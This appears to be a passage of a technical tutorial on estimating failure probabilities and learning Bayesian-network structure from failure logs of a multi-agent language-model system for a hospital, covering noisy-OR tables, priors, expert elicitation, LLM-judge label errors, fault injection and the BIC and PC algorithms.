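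A team can test for this by comparing the row in which both parents have failed with the noisy-OR prediction. With the probabilities above, retrieval and routing both fail in about 0.74% of runs, so a log of 10,000 runs would contain about 74 such runs. Noisy-OR predicts about 63 wrong drafts among them, while the model that ignores the pages would produce about 38. The team could make the same comparison much sooner by deliberately causing both failures in 74 test runs.

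A logistic table allows a failed parent to help. It adds up the parents' effects on the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of failure:

P(G=1 | R, M) = σ(b + w_R · R + w_M · M), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A negative weight w means that the parent's failure makes a wrong draft less likely. But the weight is the same whatever the other parents do, so this formula cannot represent the routing example either, where a routing failure does harm when retrieval works and helps when it doesn't. The choice of formula also matters when both failures do harm. If we choose b and the weights to match the first three entries for G (0.03, 0.709 and 0.515), the logistic formula gives 0.988 when both parents have failed, whereas noisy-OR gives 0.8545. With only two parents, measuring the fourth entry is better than relying on either formula.

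Some evidence suggests that noisy-OR often works well enough. Henrion built a network for diagnosing root damage in apple trees with the help of a plant pathologist. The pathologist had estimated the probability of late-season growth separately for all eight combinations of three causes. The estimates were, for example, 0.6 after a warm autumn, 0.8 after late pruning and 0.9 after both. Noisy-OR gave 0.91 for both together and needed four numbers instead of eight for the whole table. For another symptom, five numbers replaced 18, and the largest difference from the pathologist's estimates was 0.15.

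Zagorecki and Druzdzel (2013), in *Knowledge Engineering for Bayesian Networks*, tested a version of noisy-OR, which allows variables with more than two states, on three existing networks. In two of them, it fitted up to half of the tables well, including some from experts and some learned from data. None of the three networks describes a system of AI agents.

### Estimating entries from counts

With enough data, a team can estimate an entry by taking the runs in which the parents had the given states and calculating the share in which the component failed. This share is unreliable when there are few such runs. For example, if routing never fails in 50 runs without input shift, the raw estimate is zero, and the network will treat such a failure as impossible.

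A Beta distribution avoids this by combining the counts with an earlier estimate, the prior. Beta(a, b) has mean a / (a + b) and carries about as much weight as a earlier failures and b earlier successes. Suppose the hospital's team thinks that the checker misses half of all errors on unfamiliar questions, and trusts this estimate about as much as ten test runs. Beta(5, 5) expresses that belief. A tester then plants errors in the drafts for 20 unfamiliar questions, and the checker misses 14 of them. If p is the true probability of a miss, then:

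prior: proportional to p⁴(1 − p)⁴

probability of the test result: proportional to p¹⁴(1 − p)⁶

updated distribution: proportional to p¹⁸(1 − p)¹⁰, which is Beta(19, 11)

The new estimate is 19/30 ≈ 0.63, between the prior estimate of 0.50 and the observed share of 0.70. The standard deviation falls from 0.15 to 0.09. The running example keeps the original 0.5. For the routing failure that never occurred in 50 runs, a prior of Beta(1, 99) would give an estimate of 1/150, or about 0.7%, instead of zero.

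The Dirichlet distribution does the same for variables with more than two states. Suppose a draft can be correct, omit a detail or recommend the wrong drug, and the prior counts are 7, 2 and 1. If the team then sees 16 correct drafts, 3 that omit a detail and 1 that recommends the wrong drug, the totals are 23, 5 and 2. Dividing each by their sum, 30, gives probabilities of about 0.77, 0.17 and 0.07.

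A prior that looks neutral for each component can be extreme for the whole system. Under a Beta(1, 1) prior, every probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely. But Wilson and colleagues note that if each of a system's k components has this prior, and the system works only when all of them work, its expected reliability is 2⁻ᵏ. For ten components, that is less than 0.1%. To make every reliability equally likely for the ten-component system, each component needs a prior with a mean reliability of about 93%.

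Each row of a full table can be estimated only from runs with that exact combination of parents' states. A data fault and an input shift coincide in 0.5% of the hospital's runs, so a log of 1,000 runs would contain about five examples. With noisy-OR, the team can calculate this row from the others. They estimate the leak from runs in which neither parent has failed, and each transmission probability from runs in which only that parent has failed, using Henrion's correction. The accuracy of the calculated row depends on how well the noisy-OR assumption holds.

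### Asking experts

When a system is new, experts may be the only source of probabilities. *Probability Elicitation for Belief Networks* (Renooij, 2001) reviews the errors they tend to make. People judge an event more likely if examples come to mind easily, so a team that has just spent a week on a stale-document incident will probably set P(D) too high. People also stay too close to any starting figure, so an engineer who is asked "is it more or less than 10%?" will tend to give a figure near 10%.

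Another common error is to neglect how frequent something is overall. In a well-known experiment, psychologists described a man drawn from a group of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. The description gave no hint of his profession, so the probability that he was an engineer was 30%, but the participants' median estimate was 50%. Similarly, someone judging whether routing caused a wrong answer may consider how typical the symptoms are of a routing failure and forget that routing rarely fails.

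Overconfidence is worst for probabilities near 0 or 1, such as leak probabilities, which are only 0.01 to 0.03 in the hospital system. But leak probabilities are also the easiest to estimate from a log, because most runs have no failed parents. The experts' time is better spent estimating probabilities for rare combinations of failures.

Renooij recommends having experts practise on events with known frequencies and asking them about both an event and its opposite. Experts often dislike writing down exact numbers, so a scale they can mark may work better. Sessions should last no more than an hour, and research on group judgements suggests using about three experts. It helps if they also worked on the graph, because they will then agree on what the variables mean.

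Wilson and colleagues add that experts should estimate only observable quantities, and should also say how hypothetical data would change their estimates. These changes can be used to work out how strong a prior should be. For example, if an expert first says that the checker misses half of the errors, but would revise this to 63% after seeing it miss 14 out of 20, the expert is giving the original estimate the weight of about ten runs, as in Beta(5, 5).

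Some probabilities need less careful estimates than others. Henrion shows that an error in the probability of a cause shrinks as it passes along the arrows. Without input shift, a data fault raises the probability of failed retrieval from 0.02 to 0.608, a difference of 0.588. If the estimate of P(D) is off by 0.05, the prediction for retrieval will be off by about 0.03.

Reasoning backwards from effects to causes can magnify errors. In the apple network, the weather records made cold damage in the region 95% likely, but nobody had reported any. The expert had put the chance of receiving no reports despite such damage at 0.025, so the lack of reports reduced the probability of damage to 33%. If that chance had been 0.1, the probability would have been 67%. A team that plans to use its network for diagnosis should therefore estimate small probabilities like this one with particular care.

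### Noisy-OR for language-model agents

The hospital's tables contain averages over many runs. Researchers have also used noisy-OR to estimate the risk that an agent is wrong in a particular run. They usually measure success with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting as half. Suppose two wrong answers have scores of 0.8 and 0.4, and three correct ones have 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The wrong answer has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so AUROC is 5/6 ≈ 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Because AUROC depends only on the ranking, halving every score leaves it unchanged, so a high AUROC does not mean that the scores would be correct as probabilities in a table.

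Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PropUQ-MAS*, calculate the risk r that an agent's output is wrong from the risks rₚ of the agents whose messages it reads:

r = 1 − (1 − u) · ∏ (1 − αₚ · rₚ)

Here u is the leak. It comes from the agent's stated confidence or from the probabilities that the model assigned to its own words. The transmission probability αₚ comes from the agent's report of how much it relied on each message. The formula uses the senders' risks because nobody knows during a run whether the senders are wrong. Passing on one number per agent treats the senders' errors as independent, a drawback that a later section works through.

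In one of their examples, agents had to work out how many hours each of four painters worked. Two agents divided the correct answer, 189, by four, and a third got it right. The summarising agent gave the wrong answer, 47.25. Its own uncertainty was only 0.10, but it had relied heavily on the two wrong agents (α = 0.9 for both), whose risks were 0.20 and 0.30. The correct agent had a risk of 0.05 and an α of 0.3. The formula gives 1 − 0.9 × 0.82 × 0.73 × 0.985 ≈ 0.469, a much better warning than 0.10.

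A weakness of this formula is that rejecting a message can only reduce the calculated risk, even when the message is right. In the same example, if the summariser had relied more on the correct agent, with an α of 0.9 and everything else unchanged, its calculated risk would have risen to 0.486.

Adding the formula to an agent's own uncertainty raised AUROC for the final answer in 67 of 72 comparisons, which covered four models, three layouts and three sets of questions. In one of the five exceptions, AUROC fell from 0.715 to 0.677. Reported reliance did help predict whether an error would spread: when a sender was wrong, the receiver repeated the error in 5% of cases with the lowest reported reliance and in 97% of those with the highest. But replacing every α with 1 usually lowered AUROC by less than 0.02, so most of the benefit came from including the senders' risks rather than from the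 values of α.

*Before Agents Speak* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same formula in HalluProp, a system that estimates risks before the agents have written anything. A trained model estimates each agent's own risk by comparing the agent's role description with the question, and estimates the transmission probabilities from the agents' roles and their number of connections. Because the agents can send messages in circles, HalluProp applies the formula to all of them repeatedly, and about three rounds are enough.

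The average AUROC was 0.846. In tests with GPT-3.5-turbo, removing transmission between agents reduced AUROC from 0.848 to 0.669. These results may not carry over to a well-built system, because Lin and colleagues gave some agents deliberately misleading role descriptions, which are easier to detect with a method that reads role descriptions. All four models they tested also date from 2024 or earlier.

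Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, drop the assumption that a wrong sender can only do harm. Their interaction-effect model reads the exchange between two agents and estimates two effects on the receiver's log-odds of error, δ₀ for a correct sender and δ₁ for a wrong one. Since nobody knows which applies, it averages them using the sender's estimated risk:

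r = σ(b + Σ [(1 − rₚ) · δ₀ + rₚ · δ₁])

The term b represents the receiver's own uncertainty. Suppose b = −1 and the receiver has rejected the sender's answer. The rejection raises the receiver's risk if the sender was right (δ₀ = +2) and lowers it if the sender was wrong (δ₁ = −1.5). The receiver's risk is 0.49 when the sender's risk is 0.3, but falls to 0.10 when the sender's risk is 0.9. Under noisy-OR, a riskier sender could never make the receiver safer. The interaction-effect model needs the receiver's reply, so it can estimate risk only after the receiver has answered.

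Ganguly and colleagues tested four-agent systems in three layouts: a chain, a fully connected group, and a hierarchy in which one agent summarises the work of three specialists. They used Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and questions from GSM8K (school mathematics), MedQA (medical exams) and WebQA (general knowledge). Their method's AUROC for the final answer was on average about 0.05 higher than that of a baseline that uses the last agent's text but not the messages it received. The average gain ranged from 0.015 for the smallest model in a chain to 0.123 for the largest in a fully connected group.

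That baseline does not use noisy-OR, so the gain shows the value of reading the exchange, not of allowing a wrong sender to help. The comparison with PropUQ-MAS is closer. On GSM8K and MedQA, PropUQ-MAS had the higher AUROC in 12 of 54 comparisons. Nine of those were among the 18 comparisons with the largest model, so the two methods were level there. PropUQ-MAS also did better with the largest model in a chain on WebQA. When Ganguly and colleagues trained their model on two sets of questions and tested it on the third, it had no clear advantage over PropUQ-MAS in seven of nine cases and was worse in one. PropUQ-MAS needs no training, so it is more practical for a team with few labelled runs.

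It is also unclear whether δ₀ and δ₁ capture the effects of correct and wrong senders. Ganguly and colleagues tested this by giving the model labels for which senders were correct, then reversing them. AUROC was higher with the reversed labels, by 0.283 in the hierarchy and 0.050 in the fully connected group. Extra training with the true labels fixed this but hardly changed the accuracy of the predictions. Without such training, the effects are therefore unsuitable for a probability table, and even with it they would be associations, not proven causes.

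In these tests, the senders and the final agent were mostly right or wrong together. On average, then, the final agent is usually more likely to be wrong when a sender is wrong, even if a receiver sometimes catches the mistake. Noisy-OR is still a reasonable starting point for tables that average over many runs, provided the team checks the rows where it has a specific reason to expect one failure to cancel another.

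## Collecting a failure log fit for learning

The numbers in the hospital's probability tables are illustrative. To estimate real ones, or to learn the arrows from data, a team needs a failure log, a table with one row per run of the system and one column per variable. Despite its name, a failure log also has to include successful runs.

### One row per run

Four rows of the hospital's log might look like this:

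| Run | Version | Set by tester | D | S | R | M | G | K | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | none | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 14 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | unknown | 0 |
| 3 | 14 | none | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | unknown | 0 |
| 4 | 15 | R | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In run 1 the doctor received outdated advice. In run 3 retrieval failed, but the model drafted the right answer anyway. In run 4 a tester swapped the retrieved pages for outdated ones, and the checker caught the resulting error.

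The version number should change whenever a model, a prompt, the search index or the checker's instructions change. The date of each run is also worth keeping, because a provider can update a hosted model without renaming it.

The team should also store the full record behind each row, so that it can relabel a column if a definition changes. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, recorded the complete input, output and any tool calls for every step, along with the prompts and the list of tools. They also examined 184 failures from an older collection that had kept only the agents' outputs, and in at least 21% of them a developer could not reliably tell the cause. OpenTelemetry, a standard for recording what software does, now defines a common format for model and tool calls, as Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) note in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*.

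The final result is a poor guide to whether each component worked. *MASIF* (Huang, Narechania and Sinha, 2026) used a model to look for local errors in 1,828 runs of agent systems. The model found at least one in 54.3% of the successful runs and 75.2% of the failed ones. With the tables from the last section, retrieval fails in 7.8% of the hospital's runs. If the team marked every component as working whenever the doctor received a correct answer, the log would show retrieval failing in only 1.9%. The team should therefore judge each component against its own specification.

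Many public collections instead record one responsible step per failed run. If a checker should have caught an error, Chen and colleagues blame the checker, not the component that made the error. They would blame only the checker for run 1, but a log used to learn the network must also record the faults in the store, retrieval and the draft. Single-step labels can also be easy to guess. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), always blaming the last step matched 88% and 96% of the labels on two sets of customer-service tasks.

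### Who supplies the labels

Automatic tests are the best source of labels where they exist. A script can check whether any returned page belongs to the current edition of a guideline, and running it on every row takes little compute. A person or a model usually has to judge a free-text draft.

People disagree about how to label failures, especially when the definitions are vague. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, agreement (Cohen's kappa) was only about 0.3 to 0.4 in a trial round. After the researchers clarified their definitions, two people labelling GitHub records reached 0.65 to 0.71.

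A model judge can label every run, but its mistakes distort the tables. Its sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and its specificity is the share of working cases that it passes. If the true failure rate is p, then:

recorded rate = sensitivity · p + (1 − specificity) · (1 − p)

Suppose the judge that labels retrieval failures has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. With a sound store and a familiar question, retrieval fails in 2% of runs, but the judge records a failure in 0.90 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98 = 6.7%. With a data fault, retrieval fails in 60.8% of runs, but the judge records a failure in 56.7%. The leak probability estimated from this log is more than three times too high, and the estimated transmission probability from D is 0.54 instead of 0.60.

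Solving the equation for p gives the correction in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025):

p = (recorded rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here, 0.017 / 0.85 = 0.02, as it should be. The team has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a human-labelled sample, and for rare failures a small error in these estimates can make the corrected rate badly wrong. If the team estimated the specificity as 0.93, the corrected failure rate would be −0.4%. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports that, with only three human labels for the rarer class in one dataset, three of the four corrected rates were negative.

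Label errors can also make the data appear to need an arrow that should not exist. For familiar questions, a draft based on failed retrieval is wrong 71% of the time whether or not the store is faulty. But when this judge labels a retrieval as failed, the draft is wrong 22% of the time with a sound store and 69% with a faulty one, because most of the failures flagged with a sound store are false alarms. An algorithm learning from these labels could easily add a direct arrow from D to G. *Improving Bayesian Network Structure Learning in the Presence of Measurement Error* (Liu, Constantinou and Guo, 2020) reports a similar mistake with 10,000 simulated rows from a standard medical network, where adding 5% errors to one variable was enough to create a false connection between two of its neighbours.

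A judge may do much worse on one model's answers than on another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for guessing. When Mistral Large judged biology answers, it scored 0.38 on Qwen 2.5 7B's and 0.09 on Gemma 3 12B's. Whenever the hospital's team replaces the drafting model, it should therefore test the judge again.

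### What a log of failures alone hides

The log should include successful runs as well as failed ones, even though the failures are what people want to understand. The table shows what the running example would produce in 100,000 runs.

| Document store | Question | All runs | Released wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Familiar | 85,500 | 827 |
| Faulty | Familiar | 4,500 | 401 |
| Sound | Unusual | 9,500 | 1,529 |
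| Faulty | Unusual | 500 | 143 |

Over all runs, data faults and input shift are independent, and the document store is faulty in 5% of runs with or without shift. Among the released wrong answers, however, the probability of a data fault is 143/1,672 = 0.086 with shift and 401/1,228 = 0.327 without it. This difference arises because the two are competing explanations for a wrong answer, the common-effect pattern described earlier. Someone who saw only these runs might wrongly conclude that unusual questions protect the document store, and collecting more failures would only make that conclusion look more certain.

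The tables would be wrong too. Every released wrong answer has G = 1 and K = 1, so it would seem that the drafting model is always wrong and the checker misses every error. In reality, 9.5% of drafts are wrong and the checker would miss an error in 23% of runs. The leak probability for retrieval would be estimated at 0.29 instead of 0.02.

A failure log also depends on who reported the failures. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* compares 397 failure records from research papers with 1,196 from GitHub, where developers report and fix software problems.

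| Kind of failure | Research papers | GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| External tool or interface fails | 2.8% | 26.3% |
| Agent misuses a tool | 2.8% | 14.9% |
| Agent plans badly | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| Agent misinterprets what it perceives | 8.6% | 1.0% |

The authors warn that neither column shows how common these failures are in practice. Public bug reports are more likely to reveal a broken connection than a bad decision inside an agent. Similarly, a hospital log built from IT support tickets would contain many timeouts, while one built from doctors' complaints would contain only the errors doctors recognised. The rows should come from the system's own record of all its runs.

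### Rare combinations

Even a complete log contains few examples of some combinations of conditions. In a log of 1,000 runs, only about five have both a data fault and an input shift, so the estimate of how often retrieval then fails has a standard error of about 0.20. Reducing that error to 0.05 takes about 80 such runs, which requires a log of about 16,000 runs.

These rows may also contain less information than their number suggests. A guideline can stay out of date for weeks, so in a log of 1,000 runs, all 50 with a data fault might come from one document. The team should count separate incidents as well as rows.

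If labelling is the main expense, the team can oversample rare cases. It can measure D and S before the search starts, then fully label 250 runs with each combination. This lowers the standard error for the rare combination to about 0.03. Choosing runs by D and S does not bias the other tables, because each is conditional on its parents and D and S come first in the graph. Only P(D) and P(S) have to come from the full log. But the team needs about 50,000 runs to find 250 with both faults.

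Choosing runs by their outcome requires reweighting. Out of 100,000 runs, the team could label all 2,900 that released a wrong answer and a random one in 20 of the rest, for a total of 7,755 labels. Each run sampled from the rest would then count 20 times. This makes the estimates noisier, because one unusual successful run counts as 20, and the team must already know which answers were wrong. Reweighting also cannot correct for runs that had no chance of being in the sample.

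### Causing failures on purpose

Fault injection adds examples of rare faults to the log without waiting for them to occur naturally. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) recommends it for communication faults that are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for. The hospital's team could put 80 unusual questions to a stale copy of the document store instead of waiting for 16,000 runs. It should also put the same questions to an up-to-date copy, to separate the effect of the fault from the difficulty of the questions. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) uses such matched inputs in 275 runs of five agent systems, with ten types of fault and a fault-free control.

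*AgentCheck* (2026) describes software that injects faults by changing what a tool returns to an agent. Five agent setups passed 92% of the tests on average when the fault was in running the tool, but only 48% when it was in the quality of the returned data, a category that includes stale documents.

An injected failure provides evidence only about its downstream effects. Run 4 helps estimate how often bad pages lead to a wrong draft, but not how often retrieval fails, because the tester made retrieval fail. The log therefore needs the "Set by tester" column.

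Teams should also keep the injected runs in which the system recovered. Public datasets often leave them out. *Aegis* (2025) keeps a run only if the injected error made the system fail, and so does Who&When Pro, a collection of 12,326 failed runs described in *ReCast* (2026). Datasets filtered this way cannot be used to estimate how often an error spreads.

Injected errors can also differ from natural ones. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple classifier that classifies each turn of a run separately. On one benchmark it located 65.7% of injected errors but only 20% of natural ones. Some of the gap may come from differences between the tasks, since all the coding failures were injected. Still, guidelines that went out of date are safer test material than pages with invented mistakes.

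### Correcting one component's output

The opposite experiment is to correct a component's output and let the rest of the system continue. In an early study, *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2017), Nushi, Kamar and colleagues paid crowd workers to do this for an image-captioning system. A detector listed words for what was in the image, a language model wrote possible captions from the list without seeing the image, and a reranker chose the best one. Workers corrected a component's output, the researchers fed the correction back into the system, and workers rated the new caption. The corrections and ratings for 1,000 images cost $1,850 in total.

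| Component corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Detector | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

The system's designers had expected the detector to matter more than the reranker. Some corrections made captions worse, which a noisy-OR table cannot represent. In one case, workers removed the incorrect word "computer" from the list for a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses. The language model assigned a low probability to a bear wearing glasses and wrote about a person instead.

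The method works only if people can read what the components pass to each other. It also shows the value of a near-perfect correction, which an engineer may not be able to make.

Later studies have used models to write the corrections. Huang and colleagues restored runs to the point of a local error, replaced the faulty step with a correction by Gemini 3.1 Pro and let the agents continue. They also replayed each run with the original step. In one system, MetaGPT, 47.2% of failed runs succeeded with a correction and 1.0% without one. In another system, tested on school mathematics problems, the figures were 49.4% and 42.1%. Without the second replay, a team would have credited the corrections for this system's successes, most of which came from trying again.

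*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) bases a benchmark on this comparison. For each proposed correction, the benchmark continues the run five times with the corrected action and five times with the original. On 62 failures, corrections by the best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points. For five of the failures, no model could repair the run with a single action. A correction that does not help is weak evidence that the component was working, because the correction may have been poor or a second component may also have failed.

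Replay also requires restoring the system exactly. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved a test environment at 24 points and restored five copies of each. The copies always matched one another, but they differed from the original run at 9 points when tools failed 5% of the time, and at 20 points when tools failed 20% of the time. They differed because the saved state did not include the position in the random number sequence that decided which calls failed. Saving that position as well made every copy match the original run. The mismatches never changed the final result in this test, which used a fixed program in place of a model, but a team should still compare its replays with the original run.

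### Repairs as natural experiments

When the hospital's team replaces an outdated guideline, it sets D to 0, so the runs before and after show the effect of an intervention the team needed to make anyway. In *Bayesian Learning of Causal Relationships for System Reliability*, Yu, Smith and Nichols (2020) proposed using maintenance records this way, drawing on those of an electricity distribution company. They tested the idea on simulated machines, using a tree-based relative of Bayesian networks. Taking repairs into account reduced the average error in estimated times between events from 0.32 to 0.28. The gain was modest and assumed a perfect description of the system.

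Real repairs can be incomplete. Yu and Smith (2022), in *Causal chain event graphs for remedial maintenance*, distinguish perfect repairs, which remove the root cause, from imperfect and uncertain ones. If the team deletes a guideline but the search index still holds a copy, the log should not show D = 0. A before-and-after comparison can also make a repair look more effective than it was. Repairs tend to follow unusually bad weeks, after which failures would often have fallen anyway, and teams may change several things at once.

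### Missing values and version changes

Even if the team leaves K blank for correct drafts, as in runs 2 and 3, the runs where K is known are not typical. Wrong drafts more often come from unusual questions, so the checker misses 31% of the errors in them, compared with the 23% it would miss if every draft contained an error. Estimating the miss rate separately for familiar and unusual questions removes this bias. The team can also fill some of the blanks by planting errors in a random sample of correct drafts.

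Blanks distort the estimated failure rate more when the failure itself causes them. Suppose the search step loses its record in half of the runs in which it fails. When the question is familiar and the store is faulty, the remaining rows would show a failure rate of 44%, although the true rate is 61%. The log should therefore give a reason for each blank, such as "no error to catch", "nobody checked" or "record lost".

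A log that spans a version change can contain associations that hold in neither version. Suppose an update reduces the share of runs with a faulty store from 10% to 2%, and the share of errors the checker would miss from 20% to 10%. If the log contains equally many runs from before and after the update, the checker's miss rate is 18% in runs with a faulty store and 15% in the others. The rates differ because most of the faulty-store runs come from the old version, which had the worse checker, even though store faults and checker misses are unrelated within each version.

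The team can analyse the versions separately or add the version as a variable, with arrows into the components that changed. If only the drafting model changed, the tables for retrieval, routing and the checker can keep their old counts, provided a test on new runs shows that the checker still catches errors as often as before. The table for G needs new data, although the old counts can serve as a weak prior.

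## Learning the graph from the log

The hospital's team drew eight arrows from its knowledge of the system. A failure log can show whether the data support those arrows and whether the team missed any. Inferring arrows from data, known as structure learning, is hard because there are so many possible graphs. Three variables allow 25 directed graphs without cycles, and seven allow 1,138,779,265. A computer checking a million graphs per second would get through the seven-variable graphs in 19 minutes, but would need about 130,000 years for ten variables.

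Practical methods therefore examine only some of the graphs. *A survey of Bayesian Network structure learning* (Kitson, Constantinou and colleagues, 2021) describes 74 algorithms and reports little agreement about which is best. Most of the algorithms either search for the highest-scoring graph or run a series of independence tests. The examples below assume that testers have planted errors in the correct drafts, so the log has a value for K in every run.

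### Scoring one arrow by hand

Suppose the log contains 1,000 runs, 100 of them with input shift. Routing fails in 21 of the 100 shifted runs and in 9 of the other 900. To decide whether the graph should contain S → M, we compare two tables for M. Without the arrow, M has a single failure probability, 30/1,000 = 0.03. With the arrow, it has two, 0.21 and 0.01. The log-likelihood of a table is the natural logarithm of the probability that it gives to the recorded outcomes:

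without the arrow: 30 ln 0.03 + 970 ln 0.97 = −134.7

with the arrow: 21 ln 0.21 + 79 ln 0.79 + 9 ln 0.01 + 891 ln 0.99 = −101.8

The arrow raises the log-likelihood by 32.9. But an extra parent can never lower the log-likelihood of the best-fitting table, even if the parent is irrelevant, so a useful score must also penalise complexity. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) does this for a log of N runs:

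BIC = log-likelihood − (ln N / 2) × number of free probabilities

The arrow adds one free probability, which costs ln(1,000)/2 = 3.45. The gain is much larger than the penalty, so we keep the arrow.

Suppose the team has only 50 runs, with one routing failure in 5 shifted runs and one in 45 unshifted runs. The failure rates are still far apart, at 20% and 2%, but the gain is only 1.10, which is less than the penalty of 1.96. We therefore drop the arrow, although it exists in the real system. When a graph is learned from a small log, a missing arrow is weak evidence that one component does not affect another.

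The number of failures matters more than the number of runs. If both failure rates in the larger log were ten times lower, 1,000 runs would give a gain of about 3.1, which is less than the penalty. A stronger cause needs fewer failures to justify its arrow. In a log of 10,000 runs, a cause present in a tenth of the runs needs about five failures if it makes failure 21 times as likely, and about 150 if it doubles the failure rate.

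The graph is even harder to learn when components have many inputs. Adding a fourth two-valued parent adds eight rows to a full table, which increases the score's penalty by 27.6 in a log of 1,000 runs. It would add only one number to a noisy-OR table, but the standard scores assume full tables.

The BDeu score (Bayesian Dirichlet equivalent uniform) handles complexity differently. Instead of using the best-fitting probabilities, it averages the likelihood over all possible probabilities, weighted by a Beta prior that counts as N′ runs spread evenly over the table. For a two-valued variable, a row with f failures and s successes contributes

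ln B(f + a, s + a) − ln B(a, a), where a = N′ / (2 × number of rows)

and B is the beta function. The user has to choose N′, and in a small log this choice can decide the result. In the 50-run example, adding S → M lowers the score by 0.19 if N′ = 1 but raises it by 2.10 if N′ = 10. Kitson and colleagues cite a study of 15 real datasets, none of which had enough data to give the same equivalence class for every N′ from 0.1 to 4. They also cite a recommendation to use N′ = 1 for small samples. A team without a good reason to choose a particular N′ can use BIC, which has no such setting.

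### Searching for the highest score

Both scores are sums with one term per variable, so adding S → M changes only the term for M, and testing a small change takes little computation. Hill climbing usually starts with no arrows. It tests every way to add, remove or reverse one arrow without creating a cycle, makes the change that raises the score most, and repeats until no single change raises it.

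The search can get stuck at a graph that any single change would make worse, even though a better graph is several changes away. One remedy is to alter the graph at random and resume the search from there. Another is tabu search, which accepts some changes that lower the score and keeps a list of recent graphs to avoid going back to them.

Exact methods are guaranteed to find the highest-scoring graph and can handle up to about 100 variables, usually with a limit on how many parents each variable can have. However, the highest-scoring graph is not always the true one. Kitson and colleagues describe a comparison on noisy data in which hill climbing and tabu search produced more accurate graphs than an exact method.

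*Bayesian Structural Learning for an Improved Diagnosis of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Olivain, Tiefenbacher and Kohl, 2021) adapts the search for BMW, whose vehicles rarely fail. Because a graph cannot contain cycles, variables whose parents are chosen late have fewer options. The method therefore chooses the failure's parents first, then the parents of those parents, and so on outwards. For the hospital, this would mean starting from Y. The resulting graph may be good for explaining a particular failure, but choosing parents in this order does not make its arrows causal.

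### Which directions the data can settle

So far we have compared the graph S → M with the graph that has no arrow between S and M. The reversed arrow, M → S, fits the log exactly as well as S → M. Its probabilities are the overall rate of routing failure (30/1,000) and the share of shifted questions among runs with a routing failure (21/30) and without one (79/970). Both graphs have three free probabilities and a log-likelihood of −426.9 for S and M together. More runs of the same kind would never distinguish the two graphs.

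An equivalence class is a set of graphs that we cannot tell apart in this way using observational data. Two graphs belong to the same class if they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same v-structures, which are places where arrows from two unconnected variables meet at a third. The hospital graph has three v-structures, D → R ← S, R → G ← M and G → Y ← K, which fix the directions of six arrows. The connections S–M and S–K could each point either way, but they cannot both point into S, because that would create a new v-structure. The class therefore contains three graphs.

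Greedy equivalence search (GES) moves between equivalence classes instead of single graphs. It adds connections until the score stops rising, then removes them until the score stops rising again. If the method's assumptions hold, GES finds the correct class as the log grows without limit. Hill climbing returns a single graph from the class, and which one it returns may depend on an irrelevant detail such as the order of the columns. A team should therefore work out the equivalence class before interpreting the direction of any arrow.

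Time order determines the two edge directions that were still undecided in the hospital graph. A question is familiar or unusual before the router or the checker receives it, so neither can have made it unusual.

Where the time order is unclear, an intervention can determine the direction of a connection. In the log, 70% of routing failures involve an unusual question. Deliberately misrouting 100 randomly chosen questions would make about 70 of them unusual if M → S were correct, but only about 10 will be unusual if S → M is correct, as in any random sample. Misrouting questions doesn't test the S–K connection, but deliberately asking unusual questions would test both connections.

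When a tester injects a fault by setting a variable, we leave that variable's own term out of the score for that run. Greedy interventional equivalence search (GIES) extends GES to such data. In simulations with 10 to 40 variables, it determined the direction of more edges than GES, and its advantage grew with the number of interventions. Repairs can also help determine directions. In the simulations by Yu and colleagues, a model that ignored repairs often failed to recover the structure even from large datasets.

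### Learning from independence tests

The PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, starts by connecting every pair of variables, then removes a connection whenever it finds that the two variables are independent given some set of others. For each pair, it tests the smallest sets first, choosing them from the variables still connected to either of the two.

One common test uses the statistic G², which is twice the log-likelihood gain from the worked example. For S and M, it is 65.9 in the log of 1,000 runs, far above the usual threshold of 3.84. In the log of 50 runs it is only 2.20, so PC would treat S and M as independent and remove the connection. With unlimited data from the hospital system, the tests would give this result:

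| Number of known variables | Connections that PC removes | Connections left |
|---|---|---|
| Start | None | 21 |
| 0 | D–S, D–M, D–K | 18 |
| 1 | R–M, R–K, M–K and G–K, given S | 14 |
| 2 | D–G and S–G, given R and M; D–Y, S–Y, R–Y and M–Y, given G and K | 8 |

The remaining eight connections are correct. *Learning Bayesian Networks with the bnlearn R Package* (2009) describes how such algorithms then add directions by finding the v-structures and filling in any other direction that follows from the ban on cycles. For example, D and S are both connected to R but not to each other, and they are independent when R is unknown. They would normally be dependent if R were their common cause or lay between them in a chain, so both arrows must point into R.

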